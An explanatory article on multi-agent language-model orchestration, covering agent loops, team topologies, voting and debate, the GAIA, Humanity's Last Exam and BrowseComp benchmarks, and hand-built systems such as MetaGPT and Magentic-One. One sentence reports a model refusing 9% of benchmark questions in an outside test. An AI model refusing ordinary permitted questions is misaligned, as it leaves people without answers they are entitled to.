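# Multi-agent LLM orchestration: from hand-built single-agent workflows to automatically designed agent teams, and how they score on benchmarks

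## Models, agents, workflows and orchestrators

Multi-agent orchestration is a way of building software on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An orchestration system divides a task among several model calls, gives each call its instructions and tools, and combines the results. A request to compare the pension rules of twelve countries might go to twelve copies of a model, each searching the web for one country, while a thirteenth writes the comparison. In the early systems, people wrote the whole arrangement by hand, usually for a single model. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported that, in the company's own testing, the model could coordinate hundreds of helper agents, or even more than a thousand. Teams often score higher than a lone model on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, but they also use far more computation,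 so it is hard to tell how much of the higher score comes from teamwork.

### From one call to a loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers bill by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. The context window is the amount of text, including its own answer, that a model can take into account at once. A model can use only the text in this window and what it learned in training. It keeps nothing between calls, so a program must resend the earlier conversation each time to continue it. Problems start well before the window is full. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect called "context rot".

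A single call to a model cannot look anything up. A programmer turns a model into an agent by adding tools and a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search query, and an ordinary program carries it out, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a step limit.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern by letting the model write both actions, which affect its environment, and "thoughts", which don't, but stay in the context and so shape the next action. For factual questions, the model had three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted the answer.

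In one of the worked examples that the researchers wrote for the model to imitate, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The first search returns a sentence about mountain building in Colorado that doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the second action looks up "eastern sector" on the same page, and the result names the High Plains. The third action searches for "High Plains" and shows that the term covers two distinct regions. The fourth narrows the search to the High Plains in the United States, where the article gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the fifth submits that range as the answer. Nobody could have written the fourth step in advance, because only the result of the third showed that it was needed.

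ReAct's early scores were modest. Using Google's PaLM-540B, it correctly answered 27.4% of questions on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Chain-of-thought, in which the same model reasoned step by step without tools, scored 29.4%. On Fever, a test of checking claims, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought 56.3%. In a sample of HotpotQA failures that the researchers read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct's failures came mostly from faulty reasoning (47%), which included repeating the same step over and over, and useless search results (23%).

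There is also some doubt about why the prompt worked. *ReAct* reported large gains on AlfWorld, a text game, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the performance to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks. On that account, mixing thoughts with actions contributed nothing. This is a serious objection to the explanation, but the loop is still in use.

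### Fixed plans, single agents and teams

The word "agent" is used broadly in this field. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, distinguishes agents, which decide their own steps, from workflows, which follow "predefined code paths". In a workflow, the plan fixes which model calls are made, in what order, and with what input. One call might write an outline, a second check it and a third write the document. A workflow can also sort incoming requests, sending refund requests to one prompt and technical problems to another, or have one call draft a translation and another criticise it, repeating until the draft passes.

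In a single-agent system, one model makes all the decisions in one continuous loop, even if it uses many tools or rereads and corrects its own work. A multi-agent system has two or more agents, each with its own context, that work on one task and exchange messages or results. Often one of them is an orchestrator, which splits the task, starts subagents for the parts and merges what they return.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a Google-led comparison of single agents with teams, put this into a formula:

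S = (A, E, C, Ω)

A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they act on, such as the web or a folder of code. C is the communication topology, which specifies which agents send messages to which others. Ω is the orchestration policy, which covers how to combine the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator may overrule a subagent, what memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. If A contains exactly one agent, the system is called single-agent.

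Each agent runs the loop described above. At step t it uses its history h(t), which begins with the task, to pick an action a(t) = π(h(t)), where π is the model's way of choosing. The environment returns an observation o(t) = E(a(t)). The pair (a(t), o(t)) is added to the end of the history, which may be cut once it outgrows the context window. Orchestration happens in C and Ω, which can differ completely between two teams with the same models and tools.

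Kim and colleagues distinguish four topologies:

- **Independent.** Several agents work alone and send their results to one collecting point. On paper this is a fan of arrows that all end at the same dot, with no line between any two agents. In the study's version the collector only joins the outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralized.** This is a star, with the orchestrator in the middle and a line to each subagent. Tasks go out and findings come back, possibly over several rounds. Subagents never write to each other.
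- **Decentralized.** Every agent has a line to every other, so five agents make ten lines. They debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** Take the star and add a few lines between subagents.

The number of model calls grows quickly as agents and rounds are added. If each agent takes ten steps per round, with one call per step, a single agent makes ten calls in one round. Three independent agents make thirty, plus one to merge the results. Three subagents under an orchestrator that runs two rounds make about sixty, plus the orchestrator's own calls.

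### Why divide a task, and what it costs

Splitting a task among agents saves space in the orchestrator's context window. A subagent can read forty web pages and send back a paragraph, so the orchestrator's window holds the paragraph instead of the pages. Splitting the work also saves time, since twelve subagents can research twelve countries at once. Each agent can have instructions and tools suited to its part, while a single agent would have to pick from a long list. A second agent can also check the first. Anthropic reports that screening users' requests for inappropriate content tends to work better as a separate call than when the model that answers also does it.

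In theory, dividing a task among subagents can even save tokens. If a single agent takes twenty steps, each adding 10,000 tokens to its history, and every call resends that history, the total input is 2.1 million tokens. That would cost $21 at GPT-6 Astra's standard rate, though the real bill would be lower because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored. Four subagents taking five steps each would send only 600,000 tokens in total.

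Real tasks rarely split cleanly between agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that, in the company's tests, teams typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The company attributes this to duplicating context across agents, sending messages between them, and summarizing at each hand-off. Kim and colleagues measured the overhead by topology, relative to one agent: 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized, 285% for centralized and 515% for hybrid.

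Using several subagents also does not guarantee that a task finishes sooner. An orchestrator that needs every result before planning the next round must wait for the slowest subagent, and steps that depend on one another cannot run in parallel.

Teams also lose context. A single agent can use its whole history, up to the limit of its context window. In a team, an agent must fit its findings into a message before another agent can use them, and Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a "coordination tax". If a subagent reads that a figure is provisional but leaves this out of its summary, the orchestrator cannot take it into account.

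### Voting, and why it helps less than it should

The simplest way to use extra model calls is self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The calls don't communicate with each other, so self-consistency is a baseline for judging what agent teams gain from coordination at the same cost.

If a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly with probability 0.6, and it is asked five times with independent answers, the majority is right about 68% of the time. That is the sum of the chances of exactly three right answers (0.346), four (0.259) and five (0.078). If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

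Voting works better on open-ended questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) argued in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones scatter. If the wrong answers are spread over dozens of different numbers, a right answer that appears 40% of the time still wins. Voting over forty samples per question raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

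Stronger models have less to gain on tests like that. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that taking fifteen samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the maths test MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, using about fifteen times the tokens. A model can't improve much on a test it has nearly solved, so this result is weak evidence about hard questions.

The larger problem is the assumption that the answers are independent. If each of five answers is right 60% of the time and all five always agree, the majority is also right 60% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that, for three voters who are each right with probability p above one half, the majority's accuracy falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 1. For p = 0.6, that is a fall from 64.8% to 60%. In the paper's own data on trading signals from language models,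 the correlation was 0.96 and the majority was right 59.9% of the time. It would have been right 64.9% of the time if the errors had been independent.

Repeated samples from one model tend to share mistakes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else the same. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched 74–77% of the time with reasoning on and 61–65% with it off. When enough samples choose the same wrong option, a vote among them selects it. But reasoning also left fewer questions where a vote could change the outcome, and Althoubi found no clear overall penalty for voting.

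Combining models from different companies helps less than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. So a second agent probably adds most when it has something the first one lacked, such as another source or a test it can run.

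### Who decides the structure

Someone or something has to settle the agents, the topology and the policy. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of the field, sort methods by when this happens: before the system goes into use, or separately for each run. Letting a search procedure or a trained model make the choice is automatic design. In practice there are four ways to do it:

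- A person writes the structure by hand.
- A search procedure tries many structures on sample problems beforehand and keeps the one that works best.
- A model composes a new team for each task as the task arrives.
- Developers train an orchestrator to direct the other agents.

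## What GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp test

Researchers need a shared set of questions to find out whether an agent team beats another team or a single agent. Three benchmarks recur in this field: GAIA (November 2023), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, January 2025) and BrowseComp (April 2025). Every question in them has one short correct answer, and graders check only that answer. This makes it easy to compare systems of any design, but researchers can't tell from a score alone whether it reflects good teamwork, a strong base model or extra searching.

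### GAIA

Researchers at Meta, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the early open-source agent project AutoGPT made *GAIA* to test general-purpose assistants (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023). They chose tasks that an ordinary person would find simple but tedious and that require a long series of accurate steps, while other benchmark makers were writing ever harder professional exam questions.

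One published GAIA example starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The task is to name the member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group who had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding anyone who never flew, and to give that time in minutes. An agent has to find the picture, identify the smaller astronaut and their group, look up the members' flight times and convert the shortest into minutes. The answer is "White; 5876".

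That is a Level 3 question. Mialon and colleagues sorted their 466 questions into three levels, mainly by how many steps and tools the annotators needed. Level 1 (146 questions) generally takes at most five steps and one tool. Level 2 (245) takes roughly five to ten steps and a mix of tools, and Level 3 (75) has no limit on either. These limits were applied loosely, and one Level 1 question, about enrolment in a clinical trial on acne, took its annotator eight steps and eight minutes in a web browser. Some questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales, which the agent must use to calculate total food sales, excluding drinks.

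The researchers wrote the first questions and paid annotators from the data company Surge AI to write more. Each question is based on a stable source such as Wikipedia, but its answer should not appear online in plain text. Two other annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 drafts, 68% passed unchanged, and the researchers fixed or dropped the rest. Only 47% passed at Level 3, which suggests that long questions with exactly one right answer are hard to write.

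Systems tested on GAIA can choose their own tools. A short program grades only the final answer, comparing it with the answer key after standardizing the format. The team published the answers to 166 questions and withheld those to the other 300 for a public leaderboard.

The first results, in percent correct, were:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
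| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| First page of web search results | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Overall, people scored 92% on GAIA, and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. People needed about 7 minutes for a Level 1 question and 18 for Level 3. The 92% is a little generous because Mialon and colleagues excluded questions that neither of the two checkers had answered correctly.

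For the GPT-4 plugin result, a researcher picked the plugins for each question, effectively doing part of the orchestrator's job. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools, did worse on Level 2 than GPT-4 without tools.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built HLE because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, until then a standard exam-style benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, including chess and classical ballet, with a strong emphasis on mathematics. One is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Biblical Hebrew.

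Nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, attracted by a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship. Each draft question was first tested on several leading models. A short-answer question was kept only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve these and picked the best, though they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to detect models that have adapted too closely to the public ones.

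About 14% of the questions require reading an image as well as text, and 24% are multiple-choice, with five or more options. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each response by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the key, accepting equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal.

Phan and colleagues ran their first tests without tools. They also tried to remove questions that a web search would answer. When a model with search correctly answered a question that a model without search had missed, a person reviewed the question and deleted it if the answer was easy to find. Developers now often report two HLE scores, one with tools and one without.

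In the first tests, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%, and o3-mini did best, with 13.4% on the text-only questions. These scores understate the models' ability. GPT-4o and o1 had both been used to filter the questions, so they had already failed every short-answer question they faced. Phan and colleagues reported no human score, and one would be hard to interpret because nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects.

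Humanity's Last Exam asked each model how confident it was in its answers. Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 73% to 89%. An orchestrator that chose the most confident answer from several agents would have had almost no reliable information to base that choice on.

### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built BrowseComp from 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. An invented example would be to name the botanist who was born in a port city, published on ferns under a married name, quarrelled in print with a former student, and has a street named after her in a town she never visited. Each clue fits too many people to search through, and a search for all four at once would probably return nothing useful, but anyone who has the right name can check it in minutes.

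An agent may search and browse the live web for as long as its developer allows. It then gives a short answer and states its confidence, and a judge model compares the answer with the answer key. The questions are meant to be hard for people too.

Scores from tests on the live web are hard to compare because pages change or vanish, and commercial search engines can alter their rankings without notice. A system that scores higher than another may have better agents or just a better search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removed this uncertainty by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

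To build BrowseComp-Plus, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question and its answer, and instructed it to find web pages that support every clue. This failed for 124 questions, and the researchers removed another 137 because they couldn't download a cited page. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages supported each clue and were enough to answer the whole question. Where o3 hadn't found enough evidence, the students searched for it themselves. The final set has 830 questions, which may be slightly easier than the original set because someone managed to find evidence for every one of them.

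The team also added distractors to the collection by having GPT-4o break each question into simpler searches, about seven on average, and gathering the pages Google returned. A typical question has about six supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

Chen and colleagues then changed only the search engine. With BM25, which matches keywords, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches texts by meaning, it answered 70.1% correctly and made slightly fewer searches. The same change raised GPT-4.1's score from 14.6% to 35.4%. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it scored 93.5%, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the right pages. The best argument for using the fixed collection in controlled studies is that changing the search engine can move the score by 14 to 21 points, and on the live web nobody can hold the search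 engine constant.

A single agent also scored higher when it searched more. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 13.4% at its low reasoning setting, with about two searches per question, and 34.6% at its high setting, with about 24. A gain of that size from a team could therefore come from extra searching, which has to be ruled out before crediting the use of multiple agents.

A hundred thousand documents is tiny next to the web. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 9.8 million, and the engine that matches by meaning still beat keyword matching. But they tested only two weak models at this size, and neither scored above about 10%. A later study, *CORE* (November 2026), tests agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, on 232 BrowseComp-derived questions with 6.1 million Wikipedia articles, and on a version that pairs BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million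 web documents.

A fixed collection also allows experiments that can't be run on the live web. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents searched the BrowseComp-Plus files with ordinary terminal commands instead of a search engine. *CAFE* (2026), which trains small search agents, describes the usual trade-off that live search is more realistic, but its changing results limit controlled and repeatable tests.

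### Which questions an orchestrator can divide

Of the three benchmarks, BrowseComp has the most work that can be divided among agents. The seven or so simpler searches that GPT-4o wrote for each question were self-contained, so subagents could run them in parallel. Subagents could also check several candidates at once, each comparing one name against the clues. But the clues identify the answer only in combination. The subagent working on ferns may return two hundred botanists, and the one working on street names may find none until it is given a name to look for.

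The steps in a GAIA question mostly depend on earlier ones, so they have to be done in order. In the astronaut question, agents must identify the smaller astronaut before they can look up flight times. Only those lookups, one per group member, can run in parallel. But GAIA does suit dividing work by skill, since one question may need image recognition, web browsing and a calculation, which a designer can assign to separate agents.

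Of the three benchmarks, HLE offers the least work to divide among agents. A question about hummingbird tendons, for example, has no obvious parts to hand out. Several agents can answer it independently and vote, criticise each other's reasoning, or look for a source, but they all need much the same expert knowledge, and agents that run on the same base model may well all lack it.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks that each require filling in a table from the live web. One table lists the date, tour name, country, city and venue of all 533 Taylor Swift concerts between January 2010 and May 2025. Hardly any entry is difficult on its own, but there are many of them and most can be looked up separately, so the benchmark rewards breadth and suits many agents searching at once.

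### How much room the benchmarks leave

Leading models are close to the maximum score on BrowseComp. In the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, that model scores 91.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 90.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 87.4%. Each score is the model's best at any effort setting. The table has no BrowseComp or HLE score for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and includes no Chinese models. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the best scores at the end of the year are probably higher. A team built on a model that already scores 91.5% can add at most 8.5 points. To show a larger gain from teamwork, researchers need a weaker base model or harder questions.

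Models have more room to improve on HLE. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. Progress was slower than that at first. *Watson & Holmes*, a February 2026 paper, reported a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard. In OpenAI's September table, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 65.0%, using tools. GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% but leads on BrowseComp, so the two benchmarks measure different things.

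Tools raise HLE scores only slightly. Tabbit, a website that restates Anthropic's release figures, lists scores without tools of 60.9% for Fable 5.1, 57.8% for Fable 5 and 56.6% for Opus 5. With tools, each model gains four to seven points. The two conditions are not strictly comparable, but the small gains fit the questions, which mostly test the base model's knowledge and reasoning. An orchestration system can improve only a limited part of the score.

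Outside tests can also produce lower scores than developers' own tests. In June 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5 with a fallback that could pass safety-flagged questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions and finished with a score of 53%.

Some of the remaining 35 points on HLE are unattainable. In an audit of 200 questions, experts disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4%. If the key were wrong in every such case, a flawless system would score about 85%.

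Few recent GAIA scores are available. The top score on the withheld questions rose from 15% in 2023 to 40.5% in October 2024, when *Long Term Memory* (2024) reported first place for Omne, a framework that combined GPT-4o and o1-preview. A year later the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tests agents under common conditions and records what they cost, listed Claude Opus 4 at 64.8% on 165 public questions. That run cost $666, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within 0.6 points of it for $122. Both models are long out of date, and a current one would presumably get much closer to the human score of 92%. At least one leading developer, OpenAI, left GAIA out of its main comparison table in September.

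A difference between two scores can also be due to chance. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). When two systems have similar scores, the difference between them has to be about 2.8 times that standard error to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Model and date | Difference needed |
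|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, public questions | 165 | 64.8% | Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | 10.3 points |
| HLE, with tools | 2,500 | 65.0% | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 2.6 points |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 91.5% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.2 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 70.1% | GPT-5, August 2025 | 4.4 points |

By this measure, the top three models on BrowseComp are tied. On GAIA's public questions, a new team design's five-point lead over the old one may be due to chance. Comparing two systems question by question can reveal somewhat smaller differences, because both face the same easy and hard questions, but few published tables include the per-question results this requires.

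WideSearch left by far the most room for improvement when it appeared. A task counts as solved only if the table has no missing, wrong or surplus entry. In 2025 the best system, which used multiple agents, succeeded 5.1% of the time, and people working alone succeeded about 20% of the time. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of filling each cell correctly would complete the 2,665-cell concert table perfectly only 7% of the time. Researchers therefore also need a finer measure. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), for example, reports partial credit for correct rows and cells as well.

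## Workflows and agent teams designed by hand

The simplest hand-written workflow is a fixed chain of prompts, each applied to the output of the one before. A shop might answer complaints with three model calls. The first extracts the facts from the customer's email, the second drafts a reply, and the third checks the draft against the refund policy. The designer writes the prompts and sets their order for that one job.

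The chain cannot return to an earlier step to correct a mistake. If the first call misreads a delivery date, the second uses the wrong date in its reply, and the third may approve that reply because it sees only the draft and the policy. Rare mistakes also add up, so five calls that are each right 95% of the time are all right only 77% of the time if their errors are independent. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) attributes "cascading hallucinations" of this kind to naive chaining.

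### A planner that calls other models

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, let a model write part of the plan. They wanted ChatGPT, which at the time worked only with text, to handle requests involving pictures and sound by calling specialised models from the Hugging Face library. Microsoft hosts the code under the name Jarvis. The system always goes through four stages:

1. **Planning.** ChatGPT turns the request into a list of tasks. Each entry gives the type of task, an identifying number, the numbers of any tasks it depends on, and its inputs.
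2. **Choosing models.** For each task, a program finds the models of the right type and keeps the most downloaded ones. ChatGPT reads their descriptions and picks one.
3. **Running them.** Tasks that depend on nothing run in parallel. The others wait, and the program then fills in the results they need.
4. **Answering.** ChatGPT writes a reply from the results.

In one example, the user supplied a photo and asked for a new image with the same pose, plus a spoken description of it. ChatGPT planned six tasks, including pose detection, image generation and text-to-speech. Image generation could start only after pose detection had finished.

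The model decides which tasks to run and how they depend on each other. People fixed everything else: the stages, the permitted task types, the format of the list, the worked examples in the prompt and the rule about downloads. How well this works depends heavily on the model doing the planning. On a small set of complex requests with plans written by experts, GPT-4 correctly planned 41% of the sequential requests and 58% of the branching ones, compared with 18% and 21% for GPT-3.5. When people reviewed 130 requests, they passed 91% of GPT-3.5's plans, but only 63% of the requests ended in success.

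### Two roles, a company and a conversation

Li, Hammoud and colleagues, in *CAMEL*, another system from 2023, tried to remove the person who keeps typing the next prompt. A user supplies an idea, such as a bot for trading shares, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. One model call makes the idea more specific: the bot should monitor social media for comments about a share and trade on the mood. The trader agent then gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer agent answers each with a solution. If M(t) is the conversation so far, U the instructing agent and A the assisting agent, the next instruction and solution are

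I(t+1) = U(M(t)) and S(t+1) = A(M(t), I(t+1)).

The designers still had to write many rules into the opening prompts, mostly because agents otherwise swapped roles, repeated instructions back, promised to do something and didn't, or thanked each other indefinitely. The prompts therefore fix the form of every reply and forbid the assistant to give instructions. A conversation stops when the instructing agent writes an end marker or gives no instruction for three rounds, when the assistant starts giving instructions, or after 40 messages.

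CAMEL was designed partly to produce conversations for research and training. It paired each of 50 assistant roles with each of 50 user roles and gave every pair ten tasks, which produced 25,000 conversations. Li and colleagues also compared CAMEL's solutions on 100 tasks with single answers from the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Human judges preferred CAMEL's solution 76.3% of the time and the single answer 10.4% of the time. However, GPT-4, a stronger model, had condensed each CAMEL conversation into the solution the judges read and had not worked on the single answers, which may explain some of the preference.

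MetaGPT's agents communicate through the kinds of documents a software company uses instead of open-ended chat. It has five hand-designed roles, which work in a fixed order and each produce output in a fixed format. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. An architect turns that into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, a project manager assigns the tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality engineer writes tests. The agents put their documents in a shared pool. Each agent reads only the types of document its role needs and starts work once all of them are available.

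In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents that reviewed code by reading it overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer agent run its code against tests and repair it, up to three times. This change raised the score on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, by 5.4 percentage points. MetaGPT's final scores with GPT-4, now dated, were 87.7% on MBPP and 85.9% on HumanEval, a similar set.

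*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gave developers a library for building their own teams. An AutoGen agent is anything that can receive a message and reply, such as a language model, a person or a program that runs code. In the simplest arrangement for maths problems, one agent writes Python and a second runs it and returns the output or the error message. They repeat this until a stopping condition is met. The developer chooses the agents and sets the rules for replying, stopping and asking a human, in code or in plain-language instructions.

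AutoGen can also run a group chat. Someone still has to choose the agents in it, but a manager picks the next speaker and passes each reply on to the others. The order of work can therefore change from task to task, which it can't in MetaGPT, so *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classes MetaGPT as a "static team" and AutoGen as a "dynamic network".

### Debate

Debate works like self-consistency, except that the agents read each other's answers before the final vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) formalizes the procedure. Each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. In every later round, it receives the question, its own previous answer and the other agents' answers, then writes an updated answer. After the last round, a program takes the majority answer.

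The designer fixes the number of agents, the number of rounds and the prompt with instructions for handling other agents' answers. Every agent works on the whole question. The aim is better reasoning and fewer factual errors.

With n agents and T rounds after the opening answers, a debate takes n(T + 1) model calls, so three agents and two rounds need nine calls. The number of answers read per round grows with the square of n, because every agent reads all n answers, including its own. A team of three reads nine answers per round, and a team of ten reads a hundred.

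*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reported that arithmetic scores rose with more agents and with more rounds of debate, up to about four rounds. Adding agents can also raise scores when the agents simply vote, without debating. The gain from extra rounds is better evidence that debate itself helps, because the number of voters stays the same, although each round adds computation. Giving each agent a summary of the others' answers worked better than pasting them in full.

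### Magentic-One, step by step

Unlike debate, where no agent is in charge, *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) puts one agent in charge of the whole team. The team was built at Microsoft Research with AutoGen as a general-purpose system for tasks that involve websites, files and code. It has four workers, each defined by its tool rather than a job title. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, an ordinary program with no language model, runs them.

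The orchestrator keeps two records. The task ledger holds the facts given in the request, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, some educated guesses and a plan. The guesses let the orchestrator write down something the model half remembers without treating it as established, and the team can fall back on them if time runs out. The progress ledger is a set of answers to five questions, which the orchestrator goes through before every step:

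- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Who should act next?
- What should the orchestrator tell or ask that worker?

Microsoft's announcement, also by Fourney and colleagues, illustrates the process with a GAIA question. The user supplies an image of a Python script and a list of strings. Running the script on the strings produces the web address of a C++ program. The task is to run that program and add the third and fifth integers.

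The orchestrator starts with the task ledger. The image and the strings would go under given facts, the C++ code under facts to look up, and the web address and the sum under facts to work out. It then writes a plan, and the work proceeds like this:

1. FileSurfer opens the image and extracts the Python code.
2. Coder analyses the code.
3. ComputerTerminal runs it and gets the web address.
4. WebSurfer opens the address and extracts the C++ code.
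5. Coder analyses that code.
6. ComputerTerminal runs it.

The orchestrator then decides the task is complete and reports the answer. Even in this smooth run, it goes through its five questions seven times, once before each step and once at the end.

Suppose FileSurfer misread one character of the script, so the address leads to a missing page. WebSurfer reports the error. The orchestrator notes a lack of progress, adds one to a stall counter and has WebSurfer try again. The retry fails, and so does a search for the page, which brings the counter to three. This is above the limit of two, so the orchestrator stops assigning steps. It works out what may have gone wrong and what the team has learned, updates the facts and guesses, and writes a new plan, which might begin with a second look at the image. The workers clear their contexts and start over.

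The limit of two gives the team a chance to recover from a small error without letting it follow a bad plan forever. The orchestrator can depart from the plan at any step.

To test the value of the ledgers, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only picks the next speaker. Performance on GAIA's validation set, whose answers are public, fell by 31%. This change removed the planning, the stall check and the explicit instructions together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Removing workers reduced performance by 21% to 39%, with the largest drop for FileSurfer. Sometimes the rest of the team compensated for a missing worker. When the team couldn't run code, for instance, FileSurfer read a program and the team predicted its output.

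All this checking is slow and expensive. Fourney and colleagues estimated that each task perhaps takes tens of minutes and costs several dollars. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports 71 messages in one Magentic-One run on a GAIA task and 90 in another. The workers also act one at a time, unlike the parallel subagents in Anthropic's later research system.

The stall check didn't solve the problem it was meant to solve, either. When GPT-4o classified the errors in the team's logs, the most common was persisting with actions that weren't working, such as repeating a failed search without changing the query. The second most common was accepting results without enough checking.

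### OWL and AgentOrchestra

OWL, a general-purpose system from 2025, has a similar set of workers: a web agent, a document agent, and an agent for reasoning and code. It splits the orchestrator's job between a planner, which breaks up the task, and a coordinator, which hands out the parts. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026), when a subtask fails, OWL breaks up the whole task again, which can mean repeating subtasks it has already finished. Magentic-One can first try a different instruction or worker. Another version of OWL, described in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), keeps the pairing from CAMEL, with a user agent that makes the plans and commands an assistant agent.

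*AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also puts a planning agent above a group of specialists. The planning agent keeps a list of steps, each marked as not started, in progress, completed or blocked, which serves many of the same purposes as Magentic-One's ledgers. The specialists run on different base models. One researches broadly across search engines, one operates a browser, and one analyses files and data. The answer to one difficult GAIA question depended on a table inside a PDF. The planning agent had the browser agent find and download the file, passed it to the analysis agent, and then put the answer together.

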